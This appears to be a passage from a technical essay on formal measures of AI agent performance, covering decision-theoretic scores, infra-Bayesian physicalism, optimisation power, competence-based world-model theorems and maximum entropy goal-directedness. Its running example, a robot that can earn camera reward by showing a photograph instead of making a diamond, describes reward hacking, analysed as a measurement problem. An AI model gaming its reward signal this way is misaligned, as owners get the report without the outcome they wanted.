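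If the evaluator swaps the program in after the prediction, the contents of the closed box don't depend on the program. If that box is full half the time, taking only the closed box scores 50 on average and taking both scores 51. When the prediction depends on the program and is always right, taking only the closed box scores 100 and taking both scores 1.

| How the program relates to the prediction | Takes one box | Takes both |
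| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped in afterwards, box full half the time | 50 | 51 |
| Swapped in afterwards, box always full | 100 | 101 |
| Predicted correctly 60% of the time | 60 | 41 |
| Always predicted correctly | 100 | 1 |

If the swap comes afterwards, taking both boxes scores exactly 1 more than taking one. If instead the predictor is right with probability $r$, taking one box scores $100r$ on average and taking both scores $100(1-r)+1$, so taking one box is better when $r$ exceeds 0.505.

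Only the meaning of "if the program is $Q$" changes, while the programs, the boxes and the utility function stay the same throughout. Anyone who writes a formula for the score has to choose a meaning, so the measure includes a decision theory even if its author didn't intend one.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. If the predictor scans the program after step $t$, the miracle happens first and affects the prediction, so the causal score is also 100 for one box and 1 for both. An evaluator can sometimes avoid the dispute by placing the swap at the moment when the owner actually chooses the program. That doesn't work if the predictor made its prediction earlier, for example by studying how the programmers usually work, because the choice of program then reveals something about the programmers that the predictor already knew.

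### The updateless score

Squark looked for a score that treats both the factories and the boxes sensibly, and took the idea from *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In this theory, an agent follows the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, accounting for every place where the same computation determines what happens.

The first attempt compares two forecasters who both know the laws of the world and have the same limited time to estimate the utility. Only one of them is also told that the program is $Q$. With very little time, that forecaster can't use the extra information. With unlimited time, the other forecaster can work out $Q$ from the laws, so the information adds nothing. It changes the estimate most at some amount of time in between. The size of that change can't be compared between programs, so the post uses it only to define a best agent.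 $Q$ is best if no other program does better given that the world is the sort that produces $Q$. Squark notes that nobody has proved that such a program exists.

A LessWrong proposal from 2014, the one that extended a goal about gliders to all possible worlds, gives every program a number:

$$I_U(q)=\mathbf E_T\big[\,\mathbf E_D[\,\mathbf E_L[\,U(Y(D))\mid Q(X(T))=q\,]\,]\;\big|\;N\,\big].$$

It uses two histories, one of an idealised machine that nothing can damage and one of the physical world.

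- $q$ is the program that gets the score.
- $N$ is a list of rules for how the agent's hardware works when nothing interferes with it.
- $T$ is a randomly drawn program that generates the history of the ideal machine, $X(T)$. Simpler programs are more likely, and only those that obey $N$ count.
- $Q$ reads off which agent program is loaded in the ideal machine.
- $D$ is a randomly drawn program that generates the history of the physical world, $Y(D)$. Simpler programs are again more likely, but $D$ doesn't have to obey $N$, so anvils may fall on the agent.
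- $U$ gives the physical history a utility between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbf E_T$ and $\mathbf E_D$ are averages over the random draws. $\mathbf E_L$ is the estimate of a reasoner who knows $T$ and $D$ but hasn't worked out all their consequences.

Once $T$ and $D$ are fixed, they determine everything else, so the innermost part involves no chance. The only remaining uncertainty is *logical uncertainty*, the kind a person has about the thousandth digit of $\pi$ before calculating it. In the box example, suppose the robot's program in the physical world comes from the same procedure that $T$ carries out. If the reasoner assumes that $T$ loads the one-box program, it can conclude that the robot has that program, that the predictor expected it, and that the box held 100. The same reasoning gives 1 for the program that takes both boxes (before scaling to fit between 0 and 1).

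The result for the factories is less clear. The weights of $T$ and $D$ stay the same when we assume $q$, which removes the bias that gave program 1 its advantage. But a reasoner who hasn't worked out whether $D$ describes a careful factory might still take the comment in the program as a hint. This could bring the bias back, depending on how the logical estimate works.

The 2014 proposal uses proofs to estimate each binary digit of the utility. For each digit there are two sentences, "if $T$ loads $q$, this digit is 1" and the same with 0. Random bits, read as a proof, will occasionally prove one of them, and any particular proof of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$. The estimated probability that the digit is 1 is the share of the successful proofs that prove the first sentence.

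The trouble is that $T$ loads only one program. For every other $q$, the assumption is false, and in ordinary logic a false assumption implies anything. A proof that $T$ doesn't load $q$ therefore proves both sentences at once. Suppose a sensible proof that the digit is 1 takes 100 bits, and proving both sentences by refuting the assumption takes 110. If we count only these proofs, the estimate is

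$$\frac{1+2^{-10}}{1+2\times2^{-10}}\approx0.999.$$

If the refutation takes 90 bits instead, the estimate falls to about 0.5, and the digit no longer reflects the goal. The score makes sense only if finding out what $T$ loads is harder than working out what would follow if $T$ loaded $q$. This condition on proof lengths is a form of Soares's question about what the agent could have done.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, since it averages over all programs and all proofs. If the evaluator limits the program's length and the score is well defined, a best program exists because the number of candidates is finite, but the formula doesn't help find it.

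### Finding the agent by what the universe computes

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) starts from the problem of locating the agent within a theory of physics. Such a theory describes particles and fields, so scoring an agent normally also requires a *bridge rule*, which translates physical states into the agent's observations and its outputs back into physics. AIXI has no separate physics and applies Occam's razor directly to its observations. Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) points out that scientists call a theory simple because of its equations for particles or fields, and that equations for the colours at points on a retina would be extremely complicated. If AIXI observes through a camera, "every pixel is black" is a simple event, so AIXI gives serious weight to the possibility that the laws of physics change when someone throws a towel over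 the lens.

Kosoy and Appel use hypotheses that are joint beliefs about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, without bridge rules. An operation they call the *bridge transform* determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running if the physical facts depend on its output.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit 90% of the time if the output is 1 and 20% of the time if it is 0. The lamp's two distributions differ by 0.7, so the bridge transform gives a probability of at most $1-0.7=0.3$ that the universe isn't running the program. If the lamp behaves the same in both cases, that bound is 1, so the program may not be running. The transform never makes it certain that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the world might reveal that it is.

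An agent can't use ordinary probabilities to work out which programs are running. A reasoner who is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 can't ask whether the physical facts would differ if it were 5, and would conclude that nearly every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent a belief as a set of probability distributions, without saying how likely each one is, and judge each policy by its worst case in the set. The prefix "infra-" refers to this approach.

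The agent is then located wherever the universe runs its source code $G$, and it could have followed any policy $\pi$. To evaluate a policy, one supposes that $G$ returns the action $\pi$ prescribes for an interaction history $h$, but only if the universe really ran $G$ on every earlier part of $h$. This excludes a copy that someone starts up with false memories. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative because they have proved only one result that supports it.

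They score a program against a random policy drawn from a baseline distribution $\xi$:

$$g(G)=-\log \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L(\pi)\le L(G^*)\big].$$

$L$ is the expected loss, so lower is better, and $G^*$ is the policy that $G$ follows. If 1 random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as $G$, the score is 10, using base-2 logarithms. This measure has no counterpart to AIXI, because $g$ can't be infinite and isn't defined for uncomputable agents. Kosoy and Appel expect that agents with arbitrarily high scores exist, but their results so far cover only finite sets of programs and states.

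The goal must also be about computations. For example, an agent that wants diamonds cares whether the universe runs simulations of the physics that defines diamond. Defining the goal this way avoids having to translate it each time physics changes, but someone still has to write the simulation.

In exchange, the theory restricts which goals are possible. The loss can never increase when the universe runs more programs, because any program might turn out to be running. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. For example, if an agent cares only about whether it experiences a red room or a green room, experiencing neither must be the worst outcome and experiencing both the best, but it can rank "only red" and "only green" in either order. For an agent that values only its own experiences, death is always the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse.

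Most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that an empty one would be better, but no loss function of this kind can express that preference. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human preferences may not be those of a perfect physicalist, or that the formalism is flawed. They also consider accepting the consequences. A year later, Kosoy still regarded this as the strongest objection to the theory. It is a serious objection for measuring goal achievement, because ordinary goals such as "no fires" are about things that should not happen.

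### Universal agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct way to embed AIXI, letting the same programs explain both the agent's actions and its observations, and called the result *joint AIXI*. Suppose it gives equal weight to two programs. In the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and a box is full. In the second, it presses with probability 0.1 and the box is empty. When joint AIXI considers pressing, it assigns probability 0.9 to the box being full, while ordinary AIXI would stay at 0.5. Joint AIXI's beliefs about the world thus depend on its own actions, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as a kind of evidential decision theory.

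Researchers had generally assumed that this approach fails, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which each reward repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They show that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the true rewards approaches zero. Ordinary AIXI keeps that probability above a fixed positive number because the copying environment has a short program of its own. That sequence of actions is uncomputable, however, and joint AIXI might never produce it. Rescaling the predicted probabilities to add up to 1 at every step also prevents the failure in this example, and the agent then eventually learns any deterministic environment. Whether it learns environments that involve chance is an open problem.

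*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses self-prediction to deal with other agents. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that contain them. A simplicity prior gives more weight to universes whose agents are similar, because one description can cover several of them. An agent's own choice is therefore evidence about what similar agents will do.

The effect is clearest when two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the other player's choice is fixed and equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting yields 3 on average and cooperating yields 1.5. A program that knows it faces its copy expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The paper proves that its agents' behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each policy is nearly the best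 response given the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. An evaluator who thinks the two players are less alike than they believe would give the cooperators a lower score.

The proof requires that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, which is hard to arrange for an agent that is part of that universe. Soares describes a predictor that considers only worlds that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Checking all of these worlds takes the predictor more than $t$ steps, so the world that runs the predictor isn't one of them, and the predictor gives its own existence a probability of zero. Two agents that simulate each other also face a regress, because Alice's simulation of Bob has to include Bob's simulation of Alice.

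*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this with *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. It answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of an earlier version of AIXI built on such an oracle, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle more and more closely. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that there are many reflective oracles and that all the agents have to use the same one, as if a single designer had coordinated them. Another limitation, which Wyeth and Hutter point out, is that the oracle-based AIXI still has unlimited computing power. Such an agent never has to weigh the value of an answer against the heat produced by computing it, so it would treat programs B and C in Soares's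 game as the same player.

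## Turning expected utility into a comparable score

After settling which worlds would result from running an agent, an evaluator can average the utility over those worlds. For a diamond robot that chooses Make, the average is 0.8. This number is enough to rank the robot's policies, but it can't be compared with a mail robot's average of 60 delivered letters, because the two goals use different units.

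Changing the units doesn't change the goal. If $U$ states a goal, then $U'=aU+b$ states the same goal for any positive number $a$ and any number $b$. Since

$$\mathbf E[U'\mid\pi]=a\,\mathbf E[U\mid\pi]+b,$$

every policy keeps its rank. If the owner assigns 105 to a diamond and 5 to no diamond, Make scores 85 instead of 0.8, and the robot should still choose it. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out, only ratios of differences in utility are real. On both of the owner's scales, for example, going from Wait to a coin flip between Make and Photo gains half as much as going from Wait to Make.

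Totals over several goals are therefore arbitrary too. Suppose agent A averages 0.8 on one goal and 0.2 on another, while agent B averages 0.3 and 0.6. A has the higher total, 1.0 to 0.9. If we multiply the second goal's utility function by ten, B has the higher total, 6.3 to 2.8.

### Three scores for the same robot

The *normalised score* places an agent on a scale between a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and the best available policy:

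$$\frac{\mathbf E[U\mid\pi]-\mathbf E[U\mid\text{baseline}]}{\mathbf E[U\mid\text{best}]-\mathbf E[U\mid\text{baseline}]}.$$

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves. $a$ and $b$ cancel, so the units don't matter. If 50 letters would arrive without the mail robot and the best policy would deliver 100, the mail robot scores 0.2. The diamond robot's policy Make scores 1 because the robot has no better policy.

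*Regret* is the expected utility the owner loses by running policy $\pi$ instead of the best one, $\mathbf E[U\mid\text{best}]-\mathbf E[U\mid\pi]$. It helps the owner decide whether a better robot is worth its price.

*Optimisation power* shows how rarely chance would produce a result this good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The evaluator ranks the possible outcomes, finds the share that is at least as good as the outcome $x$ that the agent achieved, and converts that share into bits:

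$$-\log_2 p(\{y : y \text{ is at least as good as } x\}).$$

The second-best of eight equally weighted outcomes earns 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Yudkowsky added that an evaluator who knows what each plan would lead to could rate plans similarly, by measuring how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans.

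With the robot's three actions weighted equally, Make is the only one whose expected utility reaches 0.8, so it has $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits on $U$. Photo and Wait tie for last place. All three actions do at least as well as they do, which gives them 0 bits. With Wait as the baseline, the scores are:

| Action | Score on U | Regret on U | Bits on U | Score on R | Regret on R | Bits on R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
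| Make | 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Photo | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

All three measures rank Make first on $U$ and Photo first on $R$. An evaluator who starts from the camera's report will give the photograph a perfect score with any of the three formulas.

### Unknown best policies and arbitrary units

The normalised score and regret both require the expected utility of the best policy, which people seldom know. In practice, evaluators have to use the best policy they have found so far, so a new agent may score above 1. Suppose that preheating the press would raise its success rate to 0.95 but nobody has noticed. Make scores 1 until somebody notices and 0.84 afterwards, although the robot hasn't changed. Some goals have no best policy, as with the press that becomes more reliable the longer it warms up. The evaluator can use the limit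 that expected utility approaches, which is 1 in that case, but no policy reaches it.

When the baseline is almost as good as the best policy, small differences in expected utility produce large differences in the normalised score. If doing nothing yields 0.79 and the best policy 0.80, a policy that yields 0.78 gets a normalised score of −1. The choice of baseline also matters when measuring how much an agent has changed the world. The normalised score doesn't show how important the goal is, so a robot that prevents fires and a robot that straightens pictures can both score 0.9.

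Regret reflects how much is at stake, but it depends on the utility scale. Wait's regret of 0.8 becomes 80 if the owner values a diamond at 100 instead of 1. Dividing regret by the best policy's expected utility removes the effect of the unit, but the result still depends on where zero is set. On the original scale, Wait's regret is 100% of Make's expected utility. If having a diamond is worth 1,000 and having none is worth 900, Make's expected utility is 980 and Wait's regret is only about 8% of that.

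### What the bits depend on

Optimisation power requires neither a unit nor a best policy, but it depends on how the available actions are counted. If the programmer splits Wait into "wait with the lamp on" and "wait with the lamp off", there are four actions, and Make's score on $U$ rises from 1.58 bits to 2. Similarly, a printer that has to print the smallest whole number it can will print 0. This scores about 33 bits if the printer can print numbers of up to ten digits and about 66 bits if it can print up to twenty, although the task is equally easy in both cases.

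Kosoy and Appel's score $g$ applies a version of this count to policies by comparing a program with random policies. Kosoy has also proposed weighting the policies by their complexity.

For outcomes, the weights should describe how likely each outcome would be if nothing were optimising. If the robot picks an action at random by default, a diamond has a probability of about 0.27, so producing one scores 1.9 bits. If the default is Wait, a diamond never appears, so producing one scores infinitely many bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argues that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem.

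The number of bits also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, all solutions to a problem are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to find one of these, and another 100 bits can raise the value by at most 0.01.

This can even reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One plan always leads to the middle outcome, so it has an expected utility of 3 and scores $\log_2(3/2)\approx0.58$ bits. Another leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. Its expected utility is only 2, but it scores 0.79 bits on average.

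Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems. He offered the definition as a gold standard for judging cruder methods. But a plan that is worse for the goal shouldn't get a higher score even in theory, so others have tried to put utility back into the score.

### Attempts to repair optimisation power

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each utility from the worst outcome, $u_{\min}$, and asking what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as $x$:

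$$-\log_2\frac{\sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)}p(y)\,[u(y)-u_{\min}]}{\sum_{y}p(y)\,[u(y)-u_{\min}]}.$$

Rescaling $u$ leaves this score unchanged, but the score can fall when it should rise. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, the best outcome scores $\log_2(19/10)\approx0.93$ bits. If the middle outcome is worth only 1, the best outcome stands out much more but scores only $\log_2(11/10)\approx0.14$ bits.

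The post instead rejects the formula because it is sensitive to the worst outcome. If we add to the first example an outcome that is worth −1,000 and can never happen, the score rises from 0.93 bits to 1.58. As the added outcome gets worse, the score approaches the plain count, which is $\log_2 3$ here, and does not become arbitrarily low as the post claims.

John Wentworth instead converts utilities into probabilities, with each outcome's probability proportional to $2^{u(x)}$. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code optimised for those probabilities. But one bit in this code equals one unit of utility, so the number of bits saved depends on the scale of the utilities. Make saves an average of 0.8 bits compared with Wait if a diamond is worth 1, and 80 bits if it is worth 100.

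There is a general obstacle to repairs of this kind. Suppose we want a measure that meets four conditions:

- It ranks plans in the same order as expected utility.
- It gives 0 to a plan that is exactly as good as the default.
- It doesn't change when we rescale the utility function.
- It gives a coin flip between two plans the average of their scores.

The last condition requires the score to be an average, over the outcomes of a plan, of some function of the outcome. The first condition requires that function to be $U$ itself, shifted and rescaled. The score is therefore expected utility with a particular zero and unit, as the normalised score is, and someone still has to choose the unit.

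Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the last condition. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities $p$ that would make the expected utility at least as high as the agent's. The size of a change from $p$ to $p'$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,p')$, which de Blanc also used to compare models. If the default is a random action, Make scores about 0.95 bits. If the default is Wait, it scores 2.3 bits, while Yudkowsky's count gives infinity. A press that never failed would still score infinity under Garrabrant's measure with either default.

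*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimising power as an input instead of a result. A parameter $k$ acts on a starting distribution over the states of the world. At $k=0$ the distribution is unchanged, and as $k$ grows, probability concentrates on states of high value. The paper keeps its definition general because there is more than one way to concentrate probability. One way is to multiply each state's probability by $2^{kU}$ and rescale so the total is 1. Starting from a random action, it then takes $k\approx3.5$ to reach Make's 80% chance of a diamond. If a diamond is worth 100 instead of 1, it takes only $k\approx0.035$, so under this rule $k$ also depends on the unit of utility.

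### Success on many goals

If an agent can only succeed or fail at each goal, its score for every goal is a probability of success between 0 and 1, so the problem of units disappears. Temporal-logic goals, such as visiting room A and later room B, work this way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use them in *General agents contain world models* to define competence over a whole class of goals.

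A simple goal in this class requires something to be true now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of such steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent receives a goal $\psi$ and then acts. It is competent up to depth $n$ with failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi').$$

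The agent's normalised score, with certain failure as the baseline, must be at least $1-\delta$ on every goal that is possible. For example, if the best policy achieves a goal half the time and $\delta=0.2$, the agent has to achieve it at least 40% of the time. The definition doesn't add up scores across goals, so it needs no simplicity prior or reference machine. The evaluator does have to choose the states used to specify the goals.

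Using certain failure as the baseline makes the standard lenient for easy goals. If the best policy delivers a parcel 99.9% of the time, an agent with $\delta=0.2$ can lose about one parcel in five and still meet the standard. The score also requires knowing the best policy for every goal, and the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, according to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026).

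### What competence implies about a world model

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can't be competent at long goals unless its policy encodes the odds of what each action leads to. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy involves no chance. Let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Anyone who can give the agent goals and look at its choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

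$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose someone empties the diamond robot's press after each run, so that the room can return to its earlier state. The press works 80% of the time, and the room has a left and a right button that do nothing. The robot's goal is either to push the left button first and get at most $k$ diamonds from the next ten runs, or to push the right button first and get more than $k$.

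The chance of at most 7 diamonds is 0.32, and the chance of at most 8 is 0.62. The best policy therefore starts with the right button for $k=7$ and with the left button for $k=8$. The owner can tell from this switch, without looking inside the robot or watching the press, that the press works between about 74% and 84% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the switch comes between $k=799$ and $k=800$, which gives the success rate almost exactly.

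A less competent robot, with $\delta=0.5$, may choose either button at $k=8$, because the less likely option has a probability of 0.38, which is more than half of 0.62. It still has to choose the right button at $k=7$ and the left at $k=9$, so the point where it switches buttons can move by only one.

The theorem's bound combines these effects. For the press, it allows an error of 0.045 at depth 201 with $\delta=0.2$, and 0.13 with $\delta=0.9$. For any $\delta$ below 1, the allowed error approaches zero as the depth grows, so even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it meets the $\delta$ bound on very long goals. However, the agent may encode almost nothing about rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the allowed error at depth 201 with $\delta=0.2$ is 0.0035, more than three times the event's probability.

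Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that agents don't need a model in this sense if they only have to achieve a goal at the next step. For example, a robot that has to produce a diamond in one step should run the press whether it works 80% or 30% of the time, so we can't infer the success rate from its choice.

Real agents are likely to fail completely at some goals even if they are good at most of them, which makes $\delta=1$ and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained had a failure rate of 1 on some goals at every depth. The researchers still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate in the theorem. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny.

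The assumption that the policy uses no chance also matters. A robot that flips a coin between the two buttons succeeds at every either–or goal at least half as often as the best policy, without knowing anything about the press. Cifuentes extends the theorem to policies that use chance, provided $\delta$ is below 0.5, which excludes this robot. The extension has a looser bound, which raises the allowed error for the press at depth 201 with $\delta=0.2$ from 0.045 to 0.073.

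Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent sees the whole state. The result still holds, even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart, because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. After choosing a button, the agent can act at random and will eventually have run the press often enough. It needs to know the odds only when it makes its first choice, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the hidden odds. Cifuentes adds that the result might be false if slow success counted for less.

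An agent whose policy encodes a model may not use that model to plan, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that it does. Competence also doesn't show what an agent would do without instructions. If the state of the diamond room includes the camera's display, then the class of goals includes both "there is a diamond" and "the display reads diamond". A competent robot has to be good at both when asked, and its score is the same whichever it would pursue on its own.

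## Telling pursuit of the goal from luck

A robot can score well on a goal without pursuing it. If a courier leaves a diamond on the table every day, the owner gets a diamond even if the robot only waits. A robot whose only goal is a report of "diamond" could hold a picture of one up to the camera, but if the room contains no picture, its best option is to run the press. Both robots have high expected utility, but an owner who plans to move them to another room would want to know whether either was pursuing diamonds, since a robot that wasn't might not produce any there.

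The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to something if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. An agent's *goal-directedness* is then how well we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given utility function.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this criterion into a formula. They didn't want to assume that only perfect agents have goals, so they needed a prediction for agents of every level of skill. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), takes three steps:

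1. For each expected utility that some policy can attain, find the most random policy that attains it. Randomness here means entropy, $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.
2. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the agent does.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess.

The first step keeps the prediction free of assumptions that the goal doesn't support. For the diamond robot, the most random policy with an expected utility of 0.4 chooses Make half the time, and Photo and Wait a quarter of the time each. A policy that flips a coin between Make and Photo also has an expected utility of 0.4, but it favors Photo over Wait, which a desire for diamonds can't explain.

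If $M_U$ is the set of policies from the first step, the goal-directedness of policy $\pi$ towards $U$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{m\in M_U}\mathbf E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log m(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is what the agent knows when it acts, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

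In the paper's example, a block of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, its expected utility is 0.6. The best predictor also gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50$, compared with $\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.69$ for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

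For a single decision, the policies in $M_U$ give each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbf E[U\mid a]}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At 0 the policy acts at random, at high values it almost always picks the best action, and at negative values it prefers bad ones. Because the measure uses the best $\beta$ for each utility function, rescaling the utility doesn't change the result. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would improve the prediction for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse's goal would be the same.

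For longer tasks, the algorithm starts with a value of $\beta$ and works backwards from the last step, calculating how good each action is if the agent chooses later actions with the same degree of randomness. This gives a complete policy for that $\beta$. The algorithm compares the policy's expected utility with the agent's, raises $\beta$ if the agent does better, lowers it if the agent does worse, and repeats. The search has a single maximum, so it can't get stuck at a local one. If the goal is unknown, a second algorithm also adjusts the utility function, such as one computed by a neural network. That search can get stuck at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound.

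### The diamond robot again

A robot that always chooses Make scores $\ln3\approx1.10$ nats towards $U$ but only 0.06 towards the camera's reward $R$. Photo would earn more reward than Make, so a robot pursuing reward should prefer Photo, and even the best predictor based on $R$ gives Make a probability of only 0.354.

| The robot always chooses | MEG towards U | MEG towards R | Signed, towards U | Signed, towards R |
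| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make | 1.10 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Photo | 0.41 | 1.10 | −0.41 | 1.10 |
| Wait | 0.41 | 1.10 | −0.41 | −1.10 |

Photo scores 0.41 even though that robot never makes a diamond, because the measure also credits consistent failure. The hypothesis that the robot avoids diamonds narrows its choice to Photo and Wait, so it predicts Photo better than a uniform guess does. MacDermott and colleagues accept this for simplicity, since steady failure is also unlikely to be an accident, but they mention a correction that makes the score negative if the agent's expected utility is below that of a random policy. The last two columns apply this correction. Even the corrected −0.41 is easy to misread, because the robot with the photograph isn't trying to avoid diamonds. Its much larger score towards $R$ describes it better.

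The measure correctly gives every robot a score of 0 in the courier example. If a diamond appears whatever the robot does, all policies have the same expected utility, so the only policy in $M_U$ is the uniform one. In the room that has no picture, only Make and Wait are available, so expected reward is a rescaled version of expected utility, and a robot that always chooses Make scores 0.69 towards both goals. No measure based on behaviour in that room could separate them.

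When an agent always takes the single best action in a one-step problem, MEG and optimisation power give the same value in different units (1.58 bits is 1.10 nats). MEG therefore, like optimisation power, depends on how the evaluator counts the available actions.

### Tests in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. At each move, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent an extra square upwards. The goal is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

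In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size:

| Squares in the goal | MEG towards the actual reward | MEG with the utility function unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The scores for the actual reward mostly fall as the goal grows, although the last one rises again. The scores with an unknown utility function stay high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that includes only those squares fits its path better. With one goal square, the search found a utility function that scores 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8, so the search probably didn't find the best fit.

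The other experiment mixed random actions into a good policy. The score towards the actual reward was 2.4 with 10% random actions, 0.20 with 50%, and close to zero with 70% or more. With an unknown utility function, the scores at these levels were 26.1, 2.9 and about 0.1. The scores fell as expected, but 2.4 is surprisingly low given that the best policies in the first experiment scored at least 16.8. A likely reason is that the policies in $M_U$ avoid serious mistakes more than minor ones, whereas an agent that errs at random is as likely to step towards the cliff as away from it. The measure may therefore underrate agents that are as likely to make serious mistakes as minor ones.

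### What the score depends on

The evaluator must choose which variables the utility function can refer to. If these include the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy again fits some goal perfectly and gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the evaluator leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, the score can be misleadingly low. The researchers recommend treating a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than as evidence that the agent has none.

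MEG also can't distinguish a final goal from a means to it. Suppose the robot makes diamonds to earn money, and its actions affect its income only through the diamonds. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the robot must score at least as high for diamonds as for money, if we consider every possible utility function over each. This can be useful, because an agent with plans for next week also shows goal-directed behaviour towards tomorrow. But an owner can't conclude from a high score for diamonds that the robot would keep making them if the price collapsed.

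To calculate the score, the evaluator must be able to run other policies in the environment, so a recording of the agent's behaviour isn't enough. Large environments may require too much computation. The score also applies only to the situations the agent encounters. Two robots that differ in a single decision at the start may spend the rest of their time in different rooms and get very different scores. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one room may fail to do so in the next because it was only correlated with the agent's real goal in the first room.

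### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

MEG keeps out made-to-measure goals by forbidding utility functions over the agent's actions. Kosoy's alternative allows any utility function but charges for its complexity. Let $C$ be complexity in bits. Let $\zeta$ be a prior, meaning the beliefs about the environment that we attribute to the agent, and $\zeta_0$ the simplicity prior. A policy $\pi$ has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least $g$ if there are some $U$ and $\zeta$ for which every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ satisfies

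$$C(\pi')\ \ge\ C(U)+D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+g.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ is the charge for beliefs that depart from the simplicity prior.

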